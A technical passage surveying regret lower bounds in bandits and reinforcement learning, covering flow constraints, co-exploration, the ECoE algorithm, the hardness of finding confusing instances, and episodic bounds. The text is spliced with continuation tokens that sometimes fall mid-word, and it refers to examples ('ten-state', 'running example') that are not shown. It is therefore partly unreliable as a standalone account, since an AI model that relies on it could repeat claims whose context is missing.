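The evidence constraint follows from the inequality E[L] ≥ E[ln X] − ln E′[X], which was also used in one of the bandit proofs. Let n be the number of times the learner plays pairs that have a positive gap in the true process but are optimal in the rival, and let X = 1/(1 + n). Every such play loses reward in the true process, so for a consistent learner and any α > 0, E[n] is below T^α once T is large. Then E[ln X] is at least about −α ln T.

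On the rival, n is almost always proportional to T, because a learner that avoided the pairs n counts and still played well would use only pairs that are optimal in the rival and have no gap in the true process. Some policy would then be optimal in both processes, which the definition rules out. By consistency, the probability under the rival that n is much smaller is at most about T^(α−1), so −ln E′[X] is at least about (1 − α) ln T. The evidence is therefore at least (1 − 2α) ln T, and α can be arbitrarily small.

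### Co-exploration

This proof also works for rivals that change optimal pairs. The bound can ignore those rivals because a consistent learner gathers far more evidence on optimal pairs than the constraint requires. The learner must visit every optimal pair more than logarithmically often, including pairs in optimal regions that it could avoid without loss. Boone and Maillard call this behaviour co-exploration.

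Two tied Bernoulli arms with mean 0.6 show why. An algorithm could pull only the first arm and have no regret. But if the second arm's mean were 0.61, the algorithm would have to detect this, and each pull of the second arm gives only kl(0.6, 0.61) ≈ 0.00021 of evidence, so it would need about 4,800 ln T pulls of that arm. If the mean were 0.601, it would need about 480,000 ln T. The second arm's mean can be arbitrarily close to 0.6, so no fixed multiple of ln T is enough.

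The argument requires the class to contain instances in which the pair's mean reward is slightly higher. It fails, for example, if rewards cannot exceed 1 and the pair already has a mean of 1.

Co-exploration does not extend to every pair with a Bellman gap of zero. A pair that leads back to the best loop can have a gap of zero, but an optimal policy uses it at most once and then stays on the loop. To use it again, the learner must first leave the loop, which loses reward. Boone and Maillard show that the expected time spent away from optimal pairs is at most a constant multiple of the regret, plus another constant. A learner with logarithmic regret therefore visits these pairs at most logarithmically often, so a confusing instance may change them.

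### Why the visits must form a flow

Boone and Maillard use a smaller example to show what goes wrong without the flow constraint. In state 1, the learner can stay, with a mean reward of 2/3, or move to state 2, with a mean reward of 1/3. From state 2 it moves back, with a mean reward of 2/3. Rewards are Bernoulli and the transitions are fixed.

Staying in state 1 is optimal, with a gain of 2/3, while the round trip has a gain of 1/2. The outward move has a gap of 1/3, and the return move has a gap of zero because its mean reward equals the optimal gain. An alternative instance in which the round trip is optimal must raise the sum of the two moves' mean rewards from 1 to more than 4/3.

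The learner makes the two moves equally often, so the closest rival has the outward mean x and return mean y that minimise kl(1/3, x) + kl(2/3, y) subject to x + y = 4/3. This raises the outward mean from 1/3 to about 0.54 and the return mean from 2/3 to about 0.80, and each round trip then gives 0.130 of evidence.

Without the flow constraint, the programme could assign the return move an unlimited rate without adding regret. This would exclude every rival that changes the return move, leaving only those that raise the outward mean above 2/3. Each outward move gives 0.231 of evidence against the closest of these, so the programme would require fewer outward moves. No learner can follow this plan, because a learner can return from state 2 only as often as it goes there.

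| | With flow constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outward mean in the closest rival | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Return mean in the closest rival | 0.80 | 0.67 (unchanged) |
| Evidence per outward move | 0.130 | 0.231 |
| Outward moves at T = 10,000 | 71 | 40 |
| Regret constant | 2.57 | 1.44 |

The proof of the flow constraint has to handle a difference in scale, because nearly all of the T steps are on optimal pairs, where they add no regret, and only about ln T visits cause regret. A small imbalance in the steps on optimal pairs could hide any pattern in the visits that cause regret. Boone and Maillard therefore merge all the states of each optimal region into a single state. Steps within a region become loops, which cannot affect the balance between entering and leaving. They prove that the remaining visits, divided by their total, approach a flow in the merged process. Any such flow can be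 extended to the original process by adding steps on optimal pairs, which add no regret, so the final bound can be stated without the merged process.

### Bandits, ergodic processes and cycles

A bandit has one state, which the learner enters and leaves in every round, so the flow constraint always holds. The evidence constraints separate by arm, and the bound reduces to the usual sum over suboptimal arms, where each term is the arm's gap divided by the smallest KL divergence from its reward distribution to one that would make it optimal.

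In an ergodic process, the optimal policy visits every state, so merging the optimal region leaves a single state. The process then behaves like a bandit in which the learner can reach any state-action pair without incurring regret along the way. Changing one pair can create a confusing instance, and the bound becomes the one from the previous section.

Boone and Maillard point out that this argument needs only one optimal policy that visits every state, even if other policies get stuck. In the two-state example of the previous section, the learner in A chooses between a fast and a slow action. If we add an action in B that stays there with a known reward of 0, a policy that uses it never returns to A, so the process is no longer ergodic. The optimal policy still visits both states, and the regret constant is still 2.43 because no change to the new action's transitions could make that action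 optimal.

In a bandit with switching costs, the state is the arm the learner used last, and changing arms costs a fixed amount. This is another case where navigation does not affect the regret constant, because the learner can again group its pulls into longer and longer blocks. Boone and Maillard recover this result from work published in 1988. The switching cost can still dominate the regret at ordinary horizons. In the running example, ten round trips at a cost of 5 per switch add more than 100 to the regret, while the leading term at T = 10,000 is about 60.

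In *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, Tranos and Proutiere (2021) had already proved a bound with both kinds of constraint for deterministic transitions. They treat the process as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. Every stationary deterministic policy ends up in a cycle, and its gain is the average reward on that cycle. They define the loss of each step as the optimal gain minus the mean reward, instead of the Bellman gap. The total loss over any flow is the same either way, because the bias terms cancel.

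Their bound is easiest to compute when no two cycles share a state-action pair. Every pair on a cycle C then has the same rate, and each cycle acts as one arm:

Σ |C| · (g − g(C)) / I(C).

The sum runs over suboptimal cycles, where |C| is the length of the cycle, g(C) is its average reward, g is the optimal gain, and I(C) is the least evidence that one lap gives against any rival model that raises the cycle's average reward to g. The outer loop of the ten-state example contributes 5 · 1/2.5 = 2 to the sum.

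Tranos and Proutiere apply it to states in a row, where the learner moves left or right and each pair of neighbours forms a cycle. They derive an explicit formula for I(C) by raising both means on the cycle by the same amount. Equal increases give the closest rival for Gaussian rewards with equal variances, but not in general. For the Bernoulli round trip above, the formula gives 0.139 instead of the minimum, 0.130, so the resulting bound of 2.40 is valid but slightly too low.

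They also study processes in which the reward depends only on the state and the learner can always stay where it is. For these processes they get the same bound as Lai and Robbins, and conclude that moving around a deterministic process need not add to the regret. This result depends on the option to stay. In Boone and Maillard's two-state example, the learner must make the return move before it can repeat the outward move, which raises the constant from 1.44 to 2.57.

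### An algorithm that attains the bound

*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) shows that this lower bound can be attained, by constructing an algorithm whose regret has the same leading term. The general scheme is called ECoE, for exploration, co-exploration and exploitation.

ECoE writes the regret constant differently, as the infimum of a ratio over all policies that give every action a positive probability. The ratio is a policy's expected loss per step divided by the evidence it collects per step against the hardest rival to exclude. A policy with a nearly minimal ratio therefore explores almost optimally.

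In the two-loop example, each step on the outer loop loses 1 and gives 0.5 of evidence against the closest rival that favours that loop. The ratio of loss to evidence for this rival is therefore 2, ignoring travel between the loops. A randomised policy also crosses between the loops occasionally. Making these crossings rarer brings the ratio closer to 2, but no such policy reaches it.

In each phase, ECoE estimates the process, its optimal regions and a good exploration policy. It then acts as follows:

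1. If the current state lies outside the estimated optimal regions, or the data do not yet exclude some confusing instance, it takes one step with the exploration policy. To exclude an instance, the evidence against it must be slightly more than ln t.
2. Otherwise, if another optimal region has too few visits, it also takes one step with the exploration policy, in order to travel there.
3. Otherwise, it chooses at random among the apparently optimal actions until it returns to the state where it began.

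The difficult part is deciding when to move between states. Boone considers two states, each with a loop of the same mean reward, where moving between the states gives no reward. In this class, going back and forth is never optimal, and every rival instance must change one of the loops. Both loops are optimal pairs, so no confusing instance exists and the regret constant is zero. An optimal algorithm may therefore cross between the states only o(ln T) times, even though co-exploration requires it to use both loops more than logarithmically often. The optimistic algorithm UCRL2 crosses on the order of ln T times, so it does not attain the bound here.

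ECoE solves this with a "square trick". It leaves a region only if some pair in another region has fewer visits than the square root of the smallest visit count in the current region. If the second loop starts with 2 visits, the algorithm leaves the first loop when its total reaches about 4 visits, the second at about 16, the first again at about 256 and the second again at about 65,000. The number of trips grows like ln ln T, and each loop still has far more than ln T visits. Boone and Maillard conjecture that co-exploration adds a positive term of order ln ln T to the regret even in simple processes. The corresponding term for bandits with bounded rewards is negative.

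### A constant that jumps

ECoE requires the optimal pairs and the regret constant, but only estimates of the process are available. Very similar processes can have very different constants. In an example by Boone, the learner can stay in one state or go back and forth between two, and a parameter θ sets how much the round trip loses. At θ = 0, the round trip is also optimal, and the constant is 0.4/kl(0.1, 0.5) ≈ 1.09. For small positive θ, the learner must gather evidence that the round trip is worse, and the constant is about 1/(2θ), which is 50 for θ = 0.01 and 500 for θ = 0.001.

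The same jump occurs in a bandit when two tied arms become nearly tied. It does not affect algorithms such as IMED and KL-UCB, because they never compute the regret constant. ECoE does compute it, and random error in the estimates almost always breaks a tie. An algorithm that ignored this error would treat one of two equally good regions as suboptimal and could plan an enormous amount of unnecessary exploration.

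To fix this, Boone treats nearly optimal pairs as optimal. If a pair's estimated gap is below a threshold, the algorithm raises the pair's estimated reward by that gap. Suppose two loops both have a true mean of 0.5, but the estimates are 0.52 for one and slightly less for the other. With a threshold of 0.05, both count as 0.52 and the tie is restored. This recovers the true optimal pairs if the threshold is large compared with the estimation error and small compared with the difference in gain between the best and second-best policies. If a pair is slightly suboptimal, the algorithm detects this once the threshold has fallen below the pair's gap.

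Two further changes make the computed exploration policy stable. Each action must receive at least a small share of the plays in its state, and a small quadratic penalty gives the programme a unique solution. The modified constant varies continuously with the process, as long as the set of possible transitions stays the same, and it approaches the true constant as the modifications shrink.

ECoE*, the version with a proof, attains the regret constant on every communicating process with Bernoulli rewards whose means lie strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that, for each pair, the designer knows either the exact transition law or nothing about it. It also assumes an oracle that computes the regret constant and performs the tests for missing evidence, so the theorem proves that the bound is tight but does not provide a practical algorithm.

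The threshold is a second obstacle to practical use. Under the theorem's settings, it equals 1/ln ln t, which is 0.45 at t = 10,000. The theorem covers the running example because a bandit is a communicating process with one state. The gaps in that example, 0.1 and 0.3, are both below 0.45, so once its estimates are accurate, ECoE* would treat all three arms as optimal at this horizon and choose among them uniformly, losing about 0.13 per round in expectation. The threshold falls below 0.3 after about 10¹² rounds and below 0.1 only after more than 10⁹⁵⁰⁰.

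### Why the closest rival can be hard to find

The oracle in the theorem solves a computationally hard problem. Checking a proposed set of exploration rates requires making sure that no confusing instance has total evidence below 1. Boone and Maillard prove that searching for such an instance is NP-complete for some discrete classes, in which each pair has a limited list of possible laws. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

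The proof encodes the knapsack problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of items fits within a weight limit and reaches a target value. For example, if the items have values 6, 5 and 4 and weights 5, 4 and 3, the second and third items together fit within a limit of 7 and reach a target of 9. Choosing the most valuable item first would leave no room for another.

The process is a ring with one block for each item. In each block, a single action leads to a "pick" state or a "skip" state, and the base instance uses the "skip" version of every action. A rival can replace any of these with a "pick" version, which is more likely to lead to the "pick" state and changes two quantities:

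- The average reward of the ring rises in proportion to the item's value, apart from small corrections.
- The evidence against the rival rises with the item's weight. The "pick" version slightly raises the mean of a Gaussian reward whose variance is inversely proportional to the weight, so the change is easier to detect for a heavier item.

With suitable constants, a rival instance with little evidence against it and a high enough average reward exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. To connect this to regret, Boone and Maillard add a state whose self-loop is optimal in the base instance. The ring is then the alternative that the learner must rule out.

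Checking whether given rates work against every rival is already hard, and computing the regret constant is harder still because it requires finding such rates. Boone and Maillard place this computation among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class for questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?".

These results do not settle the question for the classes that designers use most often, in which means and probabilities can vary continuously. The knapsack problem would be an easily solved linear programme if it allowed fractions of items. The corresponding regret problem is similar but not identical, and its complexity is open for convex classes.

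### Ways around exact search

Boone and Maillard build a confusing instance from small changes. They start with a suboptimal policy and improve the process at one state-action pair after another until that policy's gain reaches the optimum. At each step, they choose the pair where the change produces the least evidence, given the number of visits so far. They prefer a single change if one would be enough.

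In states that both policies keep visiting but where they choose different actions, the procedure makes the suboptimal action behave more like the optimal one. In states that the optimal policy does not keep visiting, the procedure only raises rewards. Restricting the changes this way leaves the optimal policy's gain unchanged, as a confusing instance requires.

The resulting instance is not always the closest. In the two-state example, raising only the outward mean to 2/3 makes the round trip as good as staying, with evidence of 0.231 per trip. The closest instance changes both means, and its evidence is only 0.130 per trip. An algorithm that relied on the first instance would overestimate its evidence and might stop exploring too soon.

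The procedure must also run for many policies. But with ten states and four actions in each, only 435 suboptimal candidates differ from a given optimal policy in one or two states. Searching only these is safe if every suboptimal policy can be improved by changing its action in at most two states. Boone and Maillard call a process k-locally improvable if the gain of every suboptimal policy can be raised by changing its action in at most k states. Ergodic processes have this property with k = 1. The processes in the knapsack proof have it only when k equals the number of states. Little is known about the cases in between.

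Each search is easier when the transitions are known, because the gain of a fixed policy is then linear in the mean rewards. If the class of rewards is also convex, finding the closest rival that favours a given policy is a convex problem with linear constraints, as in the two-state example. The infinitely many evidence constraints reduce to one per policy, although the number of policies still grows exponentially with the number of states.

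The IMED-KD algorithm (Saber, Pesquerel, Maillard and Talebi, 2024) uses this simplification, with "KD" standing for "known dynamics". As Boone and Maillard describe it, the algorithm selects the policies that seem most important to test and relies on local improvement to find better ones. It guarantees regret of order ln T, but its designers did not aim to match the regret constant exactly.

### Beyond finite processes

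For linear systems with continuous states, Radji and Maillard's MED-LQ algorithm replaces the full search with a line search. It takes the estimated system and a slightly perturbed one, each with its own best controller, and searches the line between them for a system where both controllers have the same cost. That system gives an upper bound on the confusion cost. The companion experiment with neural world models has no such shortcut. Its gradient-step counts measure search effort on one maze and do not provide a regret guarantee.

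## Deriving the bound for reinforcement learning in episodes

In an episodic decision process, the learner returns to the start after every H steps, just as a delivery vehicle returns to its depot every night. Each run of H steps is an episode, and its total reward is called the return. The learner cannot stay stuck in a state beyond the end of an episode, but optimal play may avoid some states, and the learner must give up reward to test actions there.

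The best action can depend on how many steps remain, so the step number is part of the state in this section. The learner chooses a policy before each episode and follows it until the episode ends.

### Regret over policies

Let v(π) be the expected return of policy π, and v* the highest expected return of any policy. The difference v* − v(π) is the policy gap, and the expected regret after n episodes is the sum of the gaps of the n chosen policies. If ρ(s,a) is the probability that π reaches state s and plays action a there, then

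v* − v(π) = Σ ρ(s,a) · Δ(s,a).

Here Δ(s,a) is the Bellman gap, with the loss counted until the end of the episode.

The same probabilities determine how much the learner finds out. An episode provides information about a pair only if the learner gets there, so one episode with policy π adds expected evidence of

Σ ρ(s,a) · [KL(r, r′) + KL(p, p′)]

against a rival with reward laws r′ and transition laws p′.

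Suppose every policy reaches a certain state in 1% of episodes, and an action there has a gap of 0.2. A policy whose only mistake is this action loses 0.002 per episode, but it takes 100 episodes on average to observe the action once. Each observation therefore adds 0.2 to the expected regret, which is the same as the gap. If the learner can reach the state only by making an earlier mistake, the regret per observation is larger than the gap because it also includes the loss from that mistake.

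### The bound and its dynamics constraint

Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, derived a bound for any given episodic process, where earlier episodic bounds held only for specially constructed ones. Let ω(π) be the expected number of episodes with policy π, divided by ln n. The regret of a consistent algorithm, divided by ln n, is in the limit at least the value of this problem:

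minimise Σ ω(π) · (v* − v(π)) over all rates ω ≥ 0,

subject to the total evidence against every confusing instance being at least 1.

This is the evidence programme for structured bandits, with each policy treated as an arm. Confusing instances meet the same conditions as in processes without restarts. A policy counts as optimal if it achieves the highest possible return, regardless of what it would do in states it never reaches.

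With ten states at each of five steps and four actions in each state, there are about 10³⁰ policies. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore also write the problem with one rate for each state-action pair at each step, which leaves 200 unknowns. These rates must satisfy a dynamics constraint, which requires the visits to a state to equal the expected arrivals from the previous step. This constraint is the episodic counterpart of the flow constraint that Boone and Maillard later proved for processes without restarts.

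The proof assumes that, for any given state, all optimal policies have the same probability of reaching it. The share of episodes in which a consistent algorithm visits the state then approaches that probability. This assumption replaces the ergodicity assumption of the earlier pair-by-pair bound.

### What the constraint changes

Tirinzoni and colleagues first apply the bound to a binary tree designed by Xu, Ma and Du in 2021. The learner starts at the root and goes left or right at each step until it reaches a leaf, where it chooses a final action. Transitions are known, rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, and every action has mean reward zero except one final action, which has mean reward ε.

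With ten steps and two actions per state, the tree has 1,023 states and 1,024 final actions. Only ten state-action pairs have a positive Bellman gap: the nine wrong turns along the optimal path and the wrong final action at its end. In states off that path, both actions have value zero. Without the dynamics constraint, the programme could assign unlimited visits to the pairs in those states without adding regret, and the regret constant would be 20/ε.

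A real learner has to leave the optimal path to reach the other leaves, and each episode in which it does so adds ε to its regret. It must test each of the 1,023 unrewarded final actions at least (2/ε²) ln n times, because raising that action's mean to just above ε gives a confusing instance. The constant is therefore at least 2,046/ε, about a hundred times as large. This agrees with the lower bound that Xu and colleagues had proved for the tree.

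If optimal play reaches every state with positive probability, the bound reduces to the pair-by-pair formula for ergodic processes, even if some states have several optimal actions.

In a variant of the tree, a final action in the other half has mean reward κ, with κ at least 2ε. The best return is then κ, and the learner can discard the whole half that contains ε once it knows the rewards to within about κ/2. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that the regret constant is at most 12SA/κ, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. As ε approaches zero, the sum of the inverse Bellman gaps grows without limit, but the regret constant does not exceed this bound.

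They also prove that the regret of the optimistic algorithm UCBVI is at most of order H⁴SA · ln n divided by the smallest positive policy gap, which does not depend on ε in the variant tree. This guarantee can be worse than one based on Bellman gaps. For example, if a mistake with a Bellman gap of 0.1 is possible only in a state that the learner reaches 1% of the time, the policy gap is 0.001.

### A tree with two choices

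*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example of the same effect. The learner first chooses left or right. Left gives a mean reward of 0.51. Right leads to a second choice, where "up" gives a mean reward of 0.01 and "down" gives a mean reward of 0. Suppose the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and the learner knows everything except these three means.

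The Bellman gap of "down" is only 0.01, the amount by which "up" is better. But "down" can be part of an optimal policy only if its mean reward exceeds 0.51. The closest confusing instance raises that mean by 0.51, and each episode that ends with "down" gives 0.51²/2 ≈ 0.130 of evidence against that instance. The learner therefore needs about 7.7 ln n such episodes to rule it out.

| Final action | Bellman gap | Return lost by the best policy through it | Episodes needed | Regret |
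|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0.50 | 8.0 ln n | 4.0 ln n |
| Down | 0.01 | 0.51 | 7.7 ln n | 3.9 ln n |

The regret constant is 7.9, which gives a leading term of about 73 for n = 10,000 episodes. A learner that had to determine whether "up" beats "down" would need at least 20,000 ln n episodes with "down", or about 184,000, even if it already knew the mean of "up". It would lose 0.51 in each of them to learn about a choice that optimal play never reaches. Dann and colleagues compare this to a car that has run a red light at a crowded intersection. How it then steers may slightly change the severity of the crash, but the useful lesson is to stop at the light.

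They prove a general version for deterministic transitions. Take a pair that no optimal policy visits, and let L(s,a) be the return lost by the best policy that does visit it. Raising the pair's mean reward by slightly more than L(s,a) makes that policy optimal and leaves the old optimal policies unchanged. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1/2 and optimal values below 1, the regret constant is at least

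Σ 1 / (H · L(s,a)),

where the sum runs over the pairs that no optimal policy visits.

The learner must visit each of these pairs about (ln n)/L(s,a)² times, and every episode with such a visit loses at least L(s,a). One episode can visit up to H of these pairs, so the proof divides by H to avoid counting the same loss more than once. In the tree with two choices, each episode tests only one unknown reward, so this division is unnecessary.

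For upper bounds, Dann and colleagues define the return gap. With deterministic transitions, it is the larger of the Bellman gap and L(s,a)/H, where L is now computed for the best policy that has made a mistake by the time it has played the pair. For "down", the return gap is 0.255 and the Bellman gap is 0.01. With random transitions, they replace L with the expected loss up to the pair, given that the learner reaches it and has made a mistake, minimized over policies.

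### What optimistic algorithms achieve

*Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) proves a logarithmic bound on the regret of StrongEuler, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state-action pair and follows the policy that then looks best. The bound holds at every horizon, and its lower-order terms are polynomial in the size of the problem. When gaps are too small for the logarithmic bound to be useful, a more general version of the bound is roughly the square root of the number of steps.

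Their bound has a term proportional to 1/Δ(s,a) for each suboptimal pair and a term proportional to 1/Δmin for each optimal pair, where Δmin is the smallest positive Bellman gap. Dann and colleagues improved the analysis of the same algorithm by replacing Bellman gaps with return gaps. In the tree with two choices, this changes the guarantee from order (ln n)/0.01 to order (ln n)/0.5, ignoring factors of H and the number of states.

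The dependence on Δmin is partly due to optimism. Simchowitz and Jamieson construct two-step processes in which one state has a small gap ε and all other gaps are at least 1/2. The sum of the inverse gaps is of order S + 1/ε, but the regret of existing optimistic algorithms is at least of order S/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

For example, suppose one of two first actions is worse by ε and leads to one of S states at random. After m uses, each state has about m/S visits and a bonus of about √(S/m). The bonuses keep the action attractive until they fall below ε, after about S/ε² uses. However, the closest confusing instance raises the rewards in all S states by ε, and each use gives ε²/2 of evidence against it, whatever S is, so about 1/ε² uses are enough, apart from the usual logarithm. With S = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is about 1 million uses instead of 100 million.

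The problem remains even when transitions are deterministic. Dann and colleagues construct a process with several optimal policies in which regret of order (ln n)/ε is possible, but every optimistic algorithm whose error probability is tuned to the horizon has regret of order S(ln n)/ε. Such algorithms keep testing state-action pairs that can also be reached after a mistake, even if optimal play already provides plenty of data on them.

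### Where the powers of H still differ

A long episode can make a small gap hard to detect. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 at all ten remaining steps or a reward of 0 at all of them. A gap of 0.1 in expected total reward then corresponds to a change of only 0.01 in the probability of the better outcome. Near a probability of one half, each observation gives about 0.0002 nats of evidence, so the learner needs about 5,000 ln n observations. A bandit arm with the same gap would need about 50 ln n. Simchowitz and Jamieson use processes of this kind to prove a lower bound of order H²/Δ for each suboptimal action at the first step.

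The table compares this bound with the guarantees for three optimistic algorithms when rewards and transitions may differ from step to step. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Term for each suboptimal pair | Term for each optimal pair |
|---|---|---|
| StrongEuler | H³/Δ | H³/Δmin |
| UCB-Hoeffding, a form of Q-learning | H⁵/Δ | H⁵/Δmin |
| MVP | H²/Δ | H²/Δmin |

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved the result for MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*. They also constructed processes with almost any chosen set of small gaps in which every suitable algorithm has regret of order H²/Δ per suboptimal pair, so the first term for MVP is optimal up to logarithmic factors in the worst case. The full statement replaces H² with the smaller of H² ln n and a variance that can be of order H³. When the variance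 is that large, the upper and lower bounds can still differ by a factor of ln n or H, whichever is smaller.

The variance here is the expected total over an episode, given that the episode passes through a particular state, so states that the learner rarely reaches count in full. The learner makes few mistakes per episode in such states, but it also learns about them more slowly, as in the example with the 1% state.

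The upper bound's term for optimal pairs still has no matching lower bound. Chen and colleagues' upper bound includes H²/Δmin for each optimal pair, while Simchowitz and Jamieson's construction gives a lower bound of only S/Δmin in total, and only for optimistic algorithms. In certain processes with many tied actions, including the binary tree, no algorithm can avoid some dependence on Δmin.

Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, proved the bound for UCB-Hoeffding. They also found two errors in AMB, an algorithm by Xu and colleagues intended to avoid the extra regret caused by optimism. AMB truncates some value estimates in a way that breaks a step of its proof, and the proof applies a concentration inequality whose conditions do not hold. Zhang and colleagues corrected the algorithm and proved a new regret bound for it based on individual gaps.

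### The search for a matching algorithm

Tirinzoni and colleagues left open how to attain their bound, and later work covers only parts of the problem. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (Wagenmaker and Foster, 2023) reports that an algorithm by Dong and Ma (2022) attains the constant of the general programme in the limit if the optimal policy is unique. But the lower-order term in the algorithm's regret bound grows with the number of policies, so the leading term dominates only at horizons doubly exponential in the number of states. In the tree with two choices, uniqueness also fails unless "left, then up" and "left, then down" count as the same policy.

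Wagenmaker and Foster's algorithm has a regret constant of at most 1 + ε times the optimum, for any chosen ε up to 1/2. The remaining terms are polynomial in the size of the problem, but the degree is very high. One factor contains the inverse of the smallest policy gap to the 24th power, and the regret bound cubes that factor. They give no efficient way to run the algorithm. They also assume that every transition has positive probability, so every policy can reach every state after the first step. This assumption excludes all the trees above and makes the dynamics constraint irrelevant.

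Boone's 2025 algorithm ECoE* appears to fill part of this gap. An episodic process becomes communicating if its last step leads back to the start. ECoE* should therefore attain the constant for trees with known transitions and Bernoulli rewards, if the learner may change its policy during an episode. It still needs an oracle for a computationally hard problem. The theorem for ECoE* does not cover unknown transitions in this setting, because the designer always knows that each step leads to the next.

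Two papers from 2026 have other aims. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm whose expected regret matches the worst-case rate √(H³SAn) without logarithmic factors, for large enough n. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) applies UCB to tree MDPs with known rewards and unknown transitions. Policies share data, so the regret bound has one gap term for each final state instead of one for each policy, and each decision takes polynomial time. The algorithm outperformed the available alternatives on three hidden-information games, the largest with millions of states. Shah and colleagues do not claim that it attains the regret constant of each instance.

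## Checking what the bound says about practical horizons

The regret constant describes very long runs, but a designer usually chooses an algorithm for a fixed number of rounds, T. At that horizon, a good algorithm often has less regret than the constant times log T, but an algorithm that never learns may too. To tell the two apart, a designer also has to test the algorithm on confusing instances.

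### Judging an algorithm in three steps

The procedure starts from a test instance with known reward laws:

1. Compute the regret constant and multiply it by ln T.
2. For each suboptimal arm, divide the algorithm's average number of pulls by (ln T)/K(νₐ, μ*).
3. Run the algorithm on confusing instances, raising one suboptimal arm above the best mean in each.

For the running example, with means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the asymptotic figure at T = 10,000 is 60. Balsubramani calls the ratio in step 2 the arm's transported fraction. The algorithm's regret divided by the asymptotic figure is an average of these fractions, weighted in proportion to Δₐ/K(νₐ, μ*). Here the middle arm has a weight of 75% and the worst arm 25%. An algorithm that pulls the middle arm half as often as in the asymptotic formula and the worst arm two and a half times as often (fractions of 0.5 and 2.5) would therefore still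 have a regret of 60.

Step 3 exposes algorithms that do well by luck, such as the rule that always pulls the first arm. Over 10,000 rounds, this rule has a regret of 100 if the middle arm's mean is 0.61 instead of 0.5, and 1,000 if it is 0.7. A designer should try several values for this mean and average over many runs.

### Why regret below the asymptotic figure is no contradiction

At a fixed horizon, the inequality behind the asymptotic proof requires only kl(p, q) of evidence, rather than ln T. Here p and q are the expected shares of rounds that the algorithm spends on arm a in the true instance and the rival instance, respectively.

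Suppose an algorithm pulls the middle arm 200 times in 10,000 rounds on the true instance, so p = 0.02. If the rival mean is 0.61, the algorithm needs thousands of pulls to distinguish it from 0.6, so q may be only 0.5. The required evidence is kl(0.02, 0.5) ≈ 0.60, which takes 24 pulls. If the rival mean is 0.7, the algorithm may reach q = 0.97. The required evidence rises to 3.34, but each pull provides 0.087, so 38 pulls are enough. Both are far below the 451 pulls in the asymptotic formula. The formula gives a larger number because it combines the small KL divergence of a rival close to a tie with an error rate that is realistic only for more distant rivals.

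Garivier and colleagues show this effect by simulating Thompson sampling on six Bernoulli arms with means between 0.005 and 0.05. The regret, averaged over 500 runs, stays far below the asymptotic lower bound even at long horizons.

### Nearly linear regret at first, a negative correction later

Garivier and colleagues also prove lower bounds for short horizons. These bounds do not require consistency. One of them assumes only that the algorithm pulls each optimal arm at least as often, on average, as a uniformly random choice would. With K arms, every arm a then satisfies

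E[Nₐ(T)] ≥ (T/K) · (1 − √(2T · K(νₐ, μ*))).

Up to T = 1/(8K(νₐ, μ*)), the algorithm must pull arm a at least half as often as uniform choice would. Arm a is best in some rival instance, where it must get at least T/K pulls. Over so few rounds the data barely distinguish the two instances, so the algorithm cannot pull arm a much less often in the true one.

For the middle arm of the running example, this phase lasts only six rounds. For two Bernoulli arms with means 0.5 and 0.49, it lasts about 625. A separate bound for all suboptimal arms together covers a period that grows with the number of arms. It assumes that the algorithm treats identical optimal arms alike and does not pull the optimal arms less when the other arms get worse. For seven arms with means from 0.043 to 0.05, the bound for the worst arm covers 231 rounds and the joint bound covers 1,619. Throughout those 1,619 rounds,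 at least 43% of the pulls must go to suboptimal arms on average. In simulations with Thompson sampling, the initial phase seemed to last longer than the bounds guarantee.

After a transition, regret grows logarithmically. For this phase, Garivier and colleagues assume an explicit guarantee that the algorithm pulls each suboptimal arm at most C(ln T)/Δₐ² times on every instance, for some constant C. For many common classes of rewards, they then prove that

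E[Nₐ(T)] ≥ (ln T)/K(νₐ, μ*) − O(ln ln T).

The correction comes from placing the rival (ln T)⁻⁴ above the best mean, a gap that shrinks as T grows. The guarantee is weak for such a small gap, so the required evidence drops from ln T to about ln T − 9 ln ln T, minus a constant. When rewards are bounded, IMED's regret falls below the leading term by a multiple of ln ln T, so the correction has the right order.

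The explicit bound is of little use at ordinary horizons. At T = 10,000, ln T is 9.2 and 9 ln ln T is 20, so the bound is negative. Even without the constant, it would become positive only after more than 10¹³ rounds. Garivier and colleagues note that other distances for the rival would also work, so the factor of 9 has no special meaning.

### Measuring the losses on film ratings

Balsubramani measured how much each step of the asymptotic proof contributes to the difference between an algorithm's regret and the limit. The arms were the ten most-rated films in the MovieLens 100K data set, and each pull drew a random rating of the chosen film. In one version, the reward was 1 if the rating had at least four stars and 0 otherwise. In another, it was the star rating rescaled to between 0 and 1.

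At T = 20,000 in the binary version, UCB1's regret was 4.0 times the limiting regret, with transported fractions from 2.9 to 4.7. IMED's regret was 0.56 times the limit, with fractions from 0.42 to 0.77. The regret of all the asymptotically optimal algorithms was between 0.53 and 0.81 times the limit.

With star ratings, IMED and a nonparametric form of Thompson sampling had regret of 0.61 to 0.66 times the limit. KL-UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling, which treated the ratings as Bernoulli rewards, had regret of 1.5 to 2.4 times the limit. The asymptotic constant for these two algorithms is 3.1 times the optimal one, because the Bernoulli divergence understates how much evidence a star rating provides.

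For the asymptotically optimal algorithms, the ratio of regret to the limit equals 1 plus the four contributions in this table.

| Step in the proof | Contribution to the ratio |
|---|---|
| Summarising the history by the expected share of pulls | +0.54 to +0.98 |
| Replacing kl(p, q) with a simpler lower bound | +0.06 to +0.07 |
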